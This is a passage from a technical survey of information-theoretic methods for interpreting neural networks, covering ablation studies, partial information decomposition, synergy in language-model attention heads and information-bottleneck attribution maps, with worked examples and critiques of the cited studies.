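Ranking all the neurons in a digit-recognition network together gave a result that agreed with Morcos and colleagues. Removing the least informative neurons first did more harm than removing neurons at random. The difference was mild in some networks and severe in those trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Within a single layer, at least in ReLU networks, removing the least informative neurons did little harm and removing the most informative did the most, as one would expect.

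Both findings can be true because layers differ. Neurons in the second hidden layer tend to carry more information about the class individually, but many of them carry the same information, so the network can spare them. Neurons in the first layer detect general features that say little about the class one at a time, but everything later depends on them. With some invented figures, the pattern looks like this:

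| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 bits | 10 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 bits | 14 points |
| C | 2 | 0.6 bits | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.8 bits | 3 points |

Within each layer, more informative neurons matter more, but this relationship reverses across the network as a whole. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues conclude that one should not compare neurons' informativeness scores across layers.

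Even within a layer, the scores were a poor guide in networks with sigmoid activations, which squeeze every sum into a value between 0 and 1, and in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Their usefulness also depended on how much redundancy a layer had. In the third hidden layer of the photograph network, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth layer, which had 500 neurons, the network failed only after about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons were removed, yet 100 of those were enough for full performance. Scoring each neuron separately cannot show that 100 are enough, because every neuron in a redundant group scores highly.

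This suggests that ranking neurons within a layer by their information about the class is a sensible way to choose which ones to test by ablation, though the test itself is still needed.

### Setting a layer at random

All the measures so far describe activations that ordinary inputs produce. Another option is to build the intervention into the measure. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, adapted "effective information", an idea from research on the brain. The experimenter ignores the data set, sets every neuron in a layer to an independent random value, with all values in its range equally likely, and records the next layer. Effective information is the mutual information between the two:

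EI = I(L₁;L₂), with L₁ set at random

Mutual information does not generally imply causation. In ordinary data, two neurons may be related because both respond to the same thing in the picture. Here, the experimenter's random numbers are the only source of variation, so any information the second layer shares with the first must be an effect of the first.

The effective information of a single connection rises and then falls as its weight grows, much as the binned estimate for the tanh neuron did in an earlier section. It peaks at a weight of about 2.72 for a sigmoid neuron, 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU, so the largest weights in a network do not necessarily have the strongest influence by this measure. The curve has this shape because Mattsson and colleagues sort activations into bins. The exact number of bits depends on the choice of bins, but they found that the general shape does not.

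Connections can also interfere with one another. Mattsson and colleagues measure the effective information of each connection on its own and call the sum the layer's sensitivity. They then subtract the effective information of the whole layer to get its degeneracy, the information lost because different causes have the same effect. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each connection transmits 1 bit on its own, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. But a sum of 1 could have come from either input, so the layer as a whole transmits only 1.5 bits, and the degeneracy is 0.5 bits.

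They tracked these quantities while small networks learned to classify irises and digits. Effective information changed most when the error was falling fastest, and was roughly flat once the networks had begun to overfit. Unnecessary layers added to a digit network changed very little during training. They ran each experiment only three times, and it is not surprising in itself that weights change most while the network is learning fastest.

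The method requires a lot of computation. Mattsson and colleagues shrank the digit pictures to 5 by 5 pixels and left out the numerals 5 to 9, so that no hidden layer needed more than six neurons. Even then, they used 10 million random samples. With eight bins per neuron, two layers of six neurons have about 69 billion possible joint states.

A more basic problem is that the random inputs may never occur in practice. Suppose one neuron in a layer detects cats, another detects dogs, and no picture in the data contains both. A neuron in the next layer switches on only if both detectors are on. In normal use it never switches on, so it carries no information. When an experimenter sets the detectors at random, both are on a quarter of the time, and the effective information is 0.811 bits.

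Mattsson and colleagues regard independence from the data as an advantage, because a network's ability to generalise depends on how it responds to inputs nobody has yet collected. That is a fair point, but future pictures won't be random noise either. Effective information measures how much the wiring between two layers could transmit, not how much the network transmits when it classifies a picture or what that information is about. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which develops a successor to the theory, mentions interpreting AI systems as a promising application but does not attempt it.

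### Tests on larger models

A language model has too many subsets of neurons to search exhaustively, so recent tests use larger units. Many use attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads by how synergistic, rather than redundant, their information is, then adds random noise to some of them. Noise in the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced performance on a set of mathematics problems far more than noise in randomly chosen heads, and noise in the most redundant heads did the least damage. An observational measure therefore predicted the effect of an intervention in models far larger than the digit classifiers. However, the ranking relies on pairs of heads because a full calculation over all of them is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be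 grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains. Random heads are also a fairly weak control, because if synergistic heads are concentrated in certain layers, some of the damage may be due to the layers, as it was for Amjad and colleagues.

Geneformer is a transformer trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Some of its 324 attention heads have attention patterns that match known cases of one gene regulating another, but the model does not appear to need those heads to predict how a cell responds when an experimenter disturbs a gene. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested this by replacing the heads' attention patterns with uniform ones. Doing so for the five best-matching heads left the prediction score at 0.704, and doing so for the top ten left it at 0.703, where 0.5 is chance and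 1 is perfect.

An ablation can also go wrong for technical reasons. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the practice in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. A natural way to program the ablation, setting part of the attention block's output to zero, removes a bit of every head instead of all of one, because the model has already mixed the heads together by that stage. Accuracy can also miss an ablation's effect, since a model that already fails a task can't get much worse at it, and one that does it easily may become less confident without changing its answers. The paper's standard for a causal claim is that ablating the head has a larger effect on new data than ablating random heads or heads from the same layer. Many reports about a top-ranked head would need more evidence to meet that standard.

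Probes raise the same question, because a probe uses one direction in the space of activations, meaning one weighted sum of them, and the model may use another. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a language model that judged statements true or false. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output changed the model's answer for 13% of the statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output the most, by 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features. The features that mattered most to the probe were therefore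 not the ones that mattered most to the model, though removing them still changed some of its answers.

One test of whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to delete the probe's direction and see whether the model still works. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this test is inconclusive whatever the result, because deleting one direction doesn't remove the information. A new probe trained on the altered activations can often find it elsewhere, so a model that still works may be using what is left. In every pretrained model the paper examined, the layer where the probe was most accurate was also not the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage, so peak probe accuracy is a poor guide to where the model uses a property.

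*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions in a model's activations that seemed to encode a text's language. The original probe's accuracy then varied widely with the layer and the strength of the removal, and in some settings fell close to chance. But a retrained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time in every setting, so the activations still contained information about the language. These measurements don't show whether the model uses that information when it generates text.

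## How much information do neurons carry only in combination?

Scores for single neurons don't show how much of the neurons' information is redundant and how much is synergistic. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed partial information decomposition to separate the two. It splits the information that several sources give about a target according to which sources an observer needs to read to get it. A source can be a neuron, an attention head or anything else measurable.

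### Three measurements, four unknowns

Let A and B be two neurons and Y the target, such as the correct label. The information that the pair gives about Y has four parts:

- **Redundancy (R)** is information that either neuron supplies on its own.
- **The unique information of A (U_A)** is information that A supplies and B does not.
- **The unique information of B (U_B)** is information that B supplies and A does not.
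- **Synergy (S)** is information that an observer gets only by reading both neurons together.

A neuron on its own supplies its unique part and the redundant part, and the pair supplies everything:

I(A;Y) = R + U_A

I(B;Y) = R + U_B

I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

Researchers can calculate the three quantities on the left from the probabilities, but the right side has four unknowns. Suppose each neuron carries 0.5 bits and the pair carries 1 bit. Each neuron might hold 0.5 bits of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy. Or the pair might hold 0.5 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, with no unique information. Both solutions satisfy all three equations, as does any weighted average of the two.

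Once one of the four parts is defined, the equations give the other three. Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. A few cases need no definition. If Y is the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, each toss alone carries zero bits about Y. If R, U_A and U_B can't be negative, they must then all be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

### Why three-way information can be negative

The relay measure in the previous section started from three-way information:

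I(A;B;Y) = I(A;Y) − I(A;Y|B)

The last term is what A adds for someone who already knows B, which is I(A,B;Y) − I(B;Y), or U_A + S. Therefore

I(A;B;Y) = (R + U_A) − (U_A + S) = R − S

Three-way information is redundancy minus synergy, so it is negative when synergy is larger. For the exclusive-or it is −1 bit. Williams and Beer use the opposite sign and call the quantity interaction information, so the meaning of a reported sign depends on the paper's convention.

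This difference does not depend on the definition of redundancy, but redundancy and synergy can cancel out. Suppose the target has two bits. Neurons A and B each hold a copy of the first, and the second is the exclusive-or of two other bits, one in each neuron. Redundancy and synergy are then 1 bit each, so the three-way information is zero, as it would be for two neurons unrelated to the target.

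The measure is even harder to interpret with three sources. Williams and Beer compare two such systems. In one, the target is 1 when an odd number of the sources are 1, so an observer needs all three to learn anything about it. In the other, all three sources are copies of the target. The four-way version of the measure is +1 bit in both, so it doesn't distinguish pure synergy from pure redundancy.

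### The original measure and the AND gate

Williams and Beer define redundancy one outcome at a time. The information that A gives about a particular outcome y is

I(Y=y;A) = Σ p(a|y) log [p(y|a) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over the values a that A can take. Redundancy is the smaller of the two neurons' values for each outcome, averaged over the outcomes:

R = Σ p(y) min[I(Y=y;A), I(Y=y;B)]

If A and B are independent fair bits and Y is their logical AND, then Y is 1 only when both are 1. This happens a quarter of the time, so the entropy of Y is 0.811 bits. A and B together determine Y, so the pair carries all 0.811 bits. When A is 0, Y must be 0. When A is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing A therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty about Y on average, so A alone carries 0.311 bits, and so does B.

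When Y is 1, A must also be 1. Seeing that A is 1 raises the probability of this outcome from 1/4 to 1/2, which is worth 1 bit. When Y is 0, A is 0 two times out of three, which raises the probability of the outcome from 3/4 to 1 and is worth 0.415 bits. The other time A is 1, which lowers the probability to 1/2 and is worth −0.585 bits. The average for this outcome is 0.082 bits. B gives the same values, so

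R = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits

Neither input has any unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy. Three-way information is 0.311 − 0.5 = −0.189 bits.

The two inputs are redundant even though they are independent, because either one alone can determine that Y is 0. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from how the target depends on its sources, not from correlation between them.

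### Two bits copied to the target

Now let the target be the two bits themselves, Y = (A,B). The target has four equally likely values and 2 bits of entropy. Most people would say A and B each supply one unique bit.

The original measure gives a different answer. Whatever value the target takes, learning A raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2, which gives 1 bit of information, and so does learning B. The minimum is always 1 bit, so redundancy is 1 bit. The equations then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. The measure compares how much information each source provides about the target, but not whether the sources provide the same information. Harder and colleagues raised this objection soon after the method appeared, according to *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026).

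Some researchers defend the view that two independent bits, A and B, carry redundant information about a target that copies both. If both bits are 0, A rules out the targets 10 and 11, and B rules out 01 and 11. Both rule out 11, so their information overlaps in a sense. Of the 18 later measures that Liardi and colleagues review, 13 give zero redundancy for independent copied bits and five do not.

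Two of the later measures matter for the studies below. The minimum-mutual-information measure simply takes the smaller of the two totals:

R = min[I(A;Y), I(B;Y)]

It gives the same answer as the original for the copied bits. The other, from Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) in *Quantifying unique information*, defines unique information instead. One considers every joint distribution in which A relates to Y, and B relates to Y, exactly as they really do, but in which A and B may relate to each other differently. The unique information of A is the least that A adds to B in any of these distributions:

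U_A = min I(A;Y|B)

In the AND example, A and B relate to Y in the same way, so we can construct a distribution in which they are always equal. A then provides no information about Y beyond what B provides, so its unique information is zero. In the copy example, the target fixes both bits, so only one distribution is possible. In that distribution, A provides 1 bit beyond what B provides, and redundancy is zero.

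A third example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a third of the pictures show a cat, a third show a dog and a third show neither. One neuron switches on only for cats, and another only for dogs. Each carries 0.918 bits about the picture's class, and the pair carries all 1.585 bits. Williams and Beer use a distribution like this one, without the animals. The definitions give these decompositions, in bits:

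| Example | Measure | Redundancy | Unique, each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Original | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | Minimum mutual information | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two copied bits | Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copied bits | Minimum mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copied bits | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
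| Cat and dog neurons | Original | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cat and dog neurons | Minimum mutual information | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Cat and dog neurons | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |

The synergy of the cat and dog neurons is 0, 0.333 or 0.667 bits, depending on the definition. A study that reports synergy without naming its measure is therefore hard to interpret. The difference between redundancy and synergy must be the same under all three definitions, and it is 0.252 bits in each row.

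### More than two sources

With three sources, the same information can also be available either from A alone or from B and C together. The decomposition has one term for every collection of groups of sources in which no group contains another. It leaves out collections such as "A, or A and B together", because any information available from A is also available from A and B together.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) notes that a full decomposition has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. Williams and Beer put the number for eight sources at more than 5 × 10²². Nobody could calculate, let alone interpret, a full decomposition for a layer of 20 neurons.

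With three sources, reasonable requirements also conflict. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that Bertschinger and colleagues' measure cannot be extended to more sources without some terms becoming negative. In the standard counterexample, the sources are two independent fair bits A and B and their exclusive-or C, and the target consists of all three. Any two of the sources are independent and determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of any pair. If independent copied bits have no redundancy, no two of these sources overlap, and each supplies a separate bit. The sources then supply 3 bits in total, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy, so some other term must be negative.

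Liardi and colleagues show that every measure must allow negative terms, assign redundancy to independent copied bits, or depend on how the outcomes are labelled. They count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

A cheaper option for many sources is to subtract the sum of their separate contributions from what they supply together:

I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Y)

For two sources, this is synergy minus redundancy. Goodall and colleagues applied it to student essays, with premises as the sources and the claim they support as the target. They used language models to estimate how much each premise helped predict the words of the claim. The average was −0.34 for claims with two premises, −0.87 for three and −1.41 for four, which they interpret as a shift towards redundancy. Some of that trend may come from the formula, because if every premise supplied the same single bit,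 the result would be −1 for two premises, −2 for three and −3 for four.

For pairs of premises they also calculated a full decomposition with the minimum-mutual-information measure. In 325 cases, the average was 0.63 bits per token of redundancy and 0.32 of synergy. They take the positive synergy to mean that two premises together predict a claim better than the sum of their separate contributions. But with this measure, synergy is

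S = I(A,B;Y) − max[I(A;Y), I(B;Y)]

A positive value means only that the two premises together predict the claim better than the more predictive premise does alone. The reported figure of −0.34 means that, on average, the pair supplied less information than the sum of what each premise supplied separately.

### Early studies of trained networks

*The partial information decomposition of generative neural network models* (Tax, Mediano and Shanahan, 2017) applied the decomposition to networks that learn to generate data. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* cites it as evidence that representations move from redundancy to synergy during training. Three-way information fixes the difference between redundancy and synergy, so a change in that difference would not depend on the choice of measure, but the separate amounts would.

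In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) asked how many neurons an observer has to read together to obtain a layer's information. If one bit about the label is in a single neuron and another is in the exclusive-or of two other neurons, the average is 1.5 neurons per bit.

The average number of neurons needed per bit depends on the redundancy measure. When two neurons each copy one of two independent bits, the original measure gives 1 bit that either neuron supplies alone and 1 bit that requires both, so the average is 1.5. With the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, each bit requires one neuron, so the average is 1. The same research group later trained neurons to increase chosen parts of the decomposition, which a later section covers.

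### A synergistic core in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* examines whether language models organise information as the human brain appears to, with synergy concentrated in regions far from those that handle sensation and movement. The previous section described one of its experiments, in which adding noise to a model's most synergistic attention heads did the most damage to its mathematical performance.

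They gave models six kinds of prompt, from correcting grammar to writing consoling dialogue, and had them generate 100 tokens in response to each. At every token they recorded the length of each head's output vector. The sources were the current lengths for two heads, and the target was the same two heads' lengths at the next token. The synergy in this study is therefore information about how strongly two heads will respond one step later, not about a correct answer or the next word.

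Because the target also has two components, the researchers used an extension called integrated information decomposition. It has 16 terms, one for each combination of the four kinds of information at one step and the four kinds at the next. They measured synergy with the term that is synergistic at both steps, and redundancy with the term that is redundant at both. For each head, they averaged each measure over all the pairs that included it. They then ranked the heads on each measure and subtracted one rank from the other.

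Heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the sources were "experts" (blocks of the network, only some of which process each token). In Pythia-1B, a model with saved copies from many stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so it is learned and does not result from the transformer design alone.

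This map of the layers might look different with another definition of redundancy. The paper names the original Williams and Beer measure and tries no other. Liardi and colleagues note that several measures, including the original and that of Bertschinger and colleagues, agree for two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target, but that result does not apply here because the target is a pair. Two heads that each keep their own level from one token to the next, independently of each other, are a version of the copy example, and in the ordinary decomposition the original measure would assign them redundancy as well as synergy. The 16-term version divides these amounts further, so the effect on the ranking is unclear. Repeating the analysis with a measure that assigns no redundancy to independent copied bits would be a useful check.

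The researchers acknowledge that reducing a head's output to its length is another limitation. Two outputs of equal length can point in different directions and affect later layers differently.

The interventions are easier to interpret, because they test whether the ranking picks out important heads, regardless of what it measures. Besides the noise experiment, the researchers progressively switched off heads or experts, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model. They fed both versions the text the intact model had written, so that early differences could not build up. In all four models they tested, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities rose faster than with a random order.

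They also trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half, or a random half. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces successful attempts, updating the synergistic half gave the best results on a set of mathematics problems. It scored about 1.4 standard deviations higher than the random half and 5.0 higher than the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, there was no significant difference.

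These standard deviations measure variation between training runs, so a difference of many standard deviations can correspond to a modest gain in accuracy. Each condition had only five runs, and the researchers reported the best of the last few saved versions of each model. As in the noise experiment, some of the difference may be due to which layers the heads are in. Comparing heads from the same layers would test this.

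The researchers explain the difference between the two kinds of training by citing earlier findings that supervised training encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages general skills. This explanation may be right, but the experiment did not test it.

### Decomposing written reasoning

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, applied the method to the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. The two sources are the current reasoning step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. The analysis does not use the model's neurons. They aimed to find steps that repeat what the model has already worked out.

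Estimating probabilities takes many samples, and a single piece of reasoning gives only one, so the researchers had another language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. A small separate model converted each step, the preceding text and the answer into lists of numbers. The researchers sorted the steps, the preceding texts and the answers into ten clusters each, then calculated the four parts using Bertschinger and colleagues' measure.

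One test of the method used a problem with a known structure, in which one step calculates 3x, the next calculates 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. Most of the information about the answer was synergistic across these two steps. Adding random errors to one step reduced the synergy and that step's unique information, and increased the unique information of the correct step.

To flag repetition, they calculate an index for each step:

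index = R − η × max(U_step, S)

Here U_step is the unique information of the current step, and η is a constant of at least 1. A step counts as repetitive if the index is positive. For exact repetition, all redundancy measures that rule out negative terms give the same result. The current step adds nothing to the earlier ones, so U_step + S is zero. Since neither term can be negative, both are zero and only redundancy is left.

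Partial repetition is less clear-cut. Halder and colleagues published the four parts for three steps of one solution, calculated with different numbers of clusters. From these figures one can work out the index with their value of η, 1.25, and see how it would change with the minimum-mutual-information measure:

| Step | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 10 clusters, minimum mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
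| 4 | −0.53 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| 5 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

In this solution, changing the redundancy measure does not change which steps count as repetitive, but doubling the number of clusters narrowly changes the result for step 5. Undersampling probably contributes to this kind of instability. Ten clusters for each of three variables make 1,000 possible combinations, and 50 rewritten problems can fill at most 5% of them. The published example used 1,000 samples, which can fill at most 12.5% of the 8,000 combinations that 20 clusters per variable make.

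The researchers tested the index on PRMBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which annotators had marked redundant steps. It classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for a measure of how similar the texts were and 48.4% for a measure of how much information each step added. Because the index was wrong about more than a third of the steps, a user could not rely on it to judge an individual step.

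They also counted the repetitive steps in each solution and compared the count with the solution's length. On a set of school-level word problems, the rank correlation was 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. These figures probably overstate the relationship. Longer solutions have more steps that could be repetitive, and the researchers grouped solutions by length and averaged within each group, which removes most of the variation between individual solutions.

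Finally, they used the count to choose training data. For each of 1,000 problems they had one solution from QwQ and one from DeepSeek, and they built several training sets that differed in how repetitive the solutions were. Models trained on the less repetitive sets wrote shorter solutions with similar accuracy. But the less repetitive training solutions also tended to be shorter, so choosing the shorter solution to each problem might have worked as well.

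## Which parts of an input does a decision depend on?

The measures so far describe a network's behaviour over many inputs. Attribution methods try to explain a single decision, such as why a classifier labelled one photograph "monkey", by scoring each part of the input. Researchers usually display the scores for a picture as a heatmap.

Most attribution scores have no unit, which makes maps hard to compare. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) proposed scores in bits. They add noise inside a trained network and look for places where the noise does not harm the prediction.

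### Replacing activations with noise

Schulz and colleagues choose a layer in the middle of an image classifier, where each activation still belongs to a particular area of the picture. They measure each activation's mean μ and standard deviation σ over many pictures, then mix the activation R with Gaussian noise ε that has the same mean and standard deviation:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The later layers receive Z instead of R. At λ = 1 they get the original activation, and at λ = 0 they get pure noise. Every activation has its own λ, and an optimiser adjusts these values to minimise

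loss = prediction error + β × information passed

The prediction error is the log loss for the label that the map should explain, and β sets the penalty for each bit of information. This objective adapts the information bottleneck, which a later section covers as a theory of learning. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the λ values change.

The optimiser starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so almost everything passes, and takes ten steps. Each step uses ten copies of the picture with different noise, so one map requires 100 runs of the network. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the λ values directly. This network was faster, but its maps did worse in their tests.

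### One activation in bits

The information term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the mixture's distribution, given the activation, from the distribution of pure noise. Both are Gaussian, so for an activation with value r there is an exact formula:

bits = [−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² − 1)/2 + λ²(r − μ)²/(2σ²)] / ln 2

Suppose an activation has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 over many pictures, and its value for the picture in question is 5:

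| λ | Mean of the mixture | Standard deviation of the mixture | Cost in bits | Cost if the activation were 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no transmission) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (half) | 4 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 0.993 (starting value) | 4.99 | 0.007 | 9.35 | 6.50 |
| 1 (full) | 5 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Transmitting an activation in full takes infinitely many bits, as in the deterministic networks discussed earlier. Unusual activations take more bits than average ones, but an average activation still takes some, because the mixture varies less than the noise and so gives the later layers a more precise value.

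A layer computes many features at each location. Adding up the bits for these features gives one total per location, and enlarging the grid of totals to the size of the picture gives the map. In an example from Schulz and colleagues, the faces of some monkeys scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero.

These numbers overestimate the information that passes. The true value, I(R;Z), requires the distribution of the mixture over all pictures, P(Z), which is intractable. Schulz and colleagues substitute the noise distribution Q(Z), which treats all the activations as independent. The substitution has a known effect:

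I(R;Z) = average of D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z)) − D(P(Z)‖Q(Z))

A divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only make the estimate too high. If the activation in the example follows a Gaussian distribution and λ is 0.5 for every picture, the estimate averages 0.64 bits, while the true information is 0.5 bits. The gap is probably larger for a whole layer, where many activations carry the same information and the formula counts each copy separately. The bound also applies to the average over pictures, and a single map shows only one picture's contribution to that average.

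The bound is most useful when it is zero, which happens only when λ is zero. An area with zero bits therefore passed on only noise. If the network still made its prediction, the prediction did not require that area.

The optimiser can also remove evidence against the chosen label. In one check, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, identified 76.0% of pictures correctly without noise and 98.4% after the optimiser fitted the noise to each picture's correct label. For a picture the network originally got wrong, such a map shows what could have supported the right answer, but not why the network gave the wrong one. Raising β tenfold reduced accuracy to 42.7%, because the noise then removed useful evidence too.

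### Choosing the most informative features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, had earlier proposed L2X, which keeps a fixed number of input features, such as ten words of a film review. It looks for the subset S that maximises

I(X_S;Y)

where X_S is the selected part of the input and Y is the model's output. L2X trains two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and picks the features, and a predictor receives only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and predicts the model's output. As with a probe, a lower log loss means a higher lower bound on the mutual information. After training, one pass through the selector explains a new input.

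L2X maximises a lower bound on the information the selected features carry about the output, whereas Schulz and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the information that passes through a layer. L2X also evaluates features as a set. In one test, the output depended on the product of two features that were each uninformative alone, and L2X matched the best of the other methods.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on film reviews with an average length of 231 words. When the original model received only the ten words L2X selected, its prediction matched the one for the full review 90.8% of the time. People who saw only those words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read the full review. For a network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, the prediction from four of the 49 patches in each image matched the one from the full image 95.8% of the time.

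The training objective has a loophole. The selector sees the whole input, so it could encode the answer in its choice of words, for instance by picking the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and the predictor could learn that code. The 90.8% is evidence against this, because it comes from the original model, which had no chance to learn such a code. Separately, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) states that the objective measures mutual information only if the model and the predictor both give the true probabilities of the output for what they see. Chen and colleagues meet this condition for the model by defining the output through the model's own probabilities, but meeting it for the predictor requires a perfect predictor.

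### Deleting regions and randomising weights

Schulz and colleagues tested their maps by deletion. They divided each picture into tiles and replaced them with a constant colour, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. A good map makes the prediction collapse quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the test score is the area between the two curves. They also took pictures in which a box marked the object, and measured what share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box, counting as many pixels as the box contained. These were the results for two classifiers, using 8-by-8-pixel tiles:

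| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Inside the box, ResNet-50 | Inside the box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.460 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Schulz and colleagues | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

The other three methods in the table all use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Schulz and colleagues' method has only a small lead on deletion, and with larger tiles Guided Grad-CAM narrowly beat it on ResNet-50. They had also tuned their own settings for the deletion score, while running the other methods with the settings recommended by their inventors. The lead on boxes is much larger, but a box only shows where the object is, and a network might use something outside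 it, such as the tracks to recognise a locomotive.

In a third test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, which should change any map that explains the network. Randomising only the last layer reduced the similarity between the old and new maps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical maps score 1. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed similar even when much of the network was random, although that method had done fairly well on deletion. A method can therefore score well on deletion even if its maps don't reflect what the network has learned.

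### Transformers and pictures with captions

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied the noise method to the language model BERT and reported that it beat two other methods in deletion tests on four data sets. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) adapted the method to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Their version, M2IB, keeps only the information needed for the match.

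Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, raised several objections to M2IB. Its maps vary from run to run because the noise is random, they depend on β, and they cannot show evidence against a match because a divergence is never negative. Their own method uses no noise. It multiplies a whole layer by a single λ, increases λ from 0 to 1, and credits each activation z with its share of the change in the match score:

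contribution of z = ∫₀¹ z × (slope of the score with respect to that activation) dλ

Contributions can be negative, and they add up to the total change. On one set of captioned pictures, keeping only the highlighted parts of each picture reduced the match score by 0.94, compared with 1.12 for M2IB. Keeping only the highlighted words reduced it by 0.27, compared with 1.71 for M2IB.

These gains are useful, but the method no longer measures information. Zhu and colleagues justify it by letting the noise shrink to zero, which makes their bound on the information infinite for every λ above zero. In practice they replace mutual information with the match score, so the method is a gradient method and its scores are not in bits.

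Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, point out that captions collected from the web often don't fit their pictures. A bottleneck map will highlight something anyway, because its objective rewards any statistical link between the two. Their method estimates how unreliable each match is, and for unreliable pairs it uses more noise and puts less weight on preserving the match.

They tested it on pictures where the described object's location was known, and measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the true one as a percentage of the area the two cover together. With correct captions, their method scored 16.3%, M2IB 14.2% and Zhu and colleagues' method 12.0%. With deliberately altered captions, the scores were 11.8%, 8.7% and 7.1%. All of these scores are low, and the ranking depends on the test. In the same study, Zhu and colleagues' method did better than M2IB at preserving the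 match score for pictures.

### Selecting a circuit with noise

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, apply the same mixture to a model's components instead of the locations in an input. Each attention head in a language model gets one λ, which is the same for every prompt in a task. Training adjusts all the λ values together to minimise

D(intact model's output ‖ noisy model's output) + β × information passed

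The heads with the highest λ form the circuit. In a finer version, each connection between components has its own λ.

Earlier methods usually replace a component's activations with those from a second, altered prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Researchers have to design these prompts for each task. The noise method doesn't need them for its search, although Bian and colleagues still used them to evaluate the circuits.

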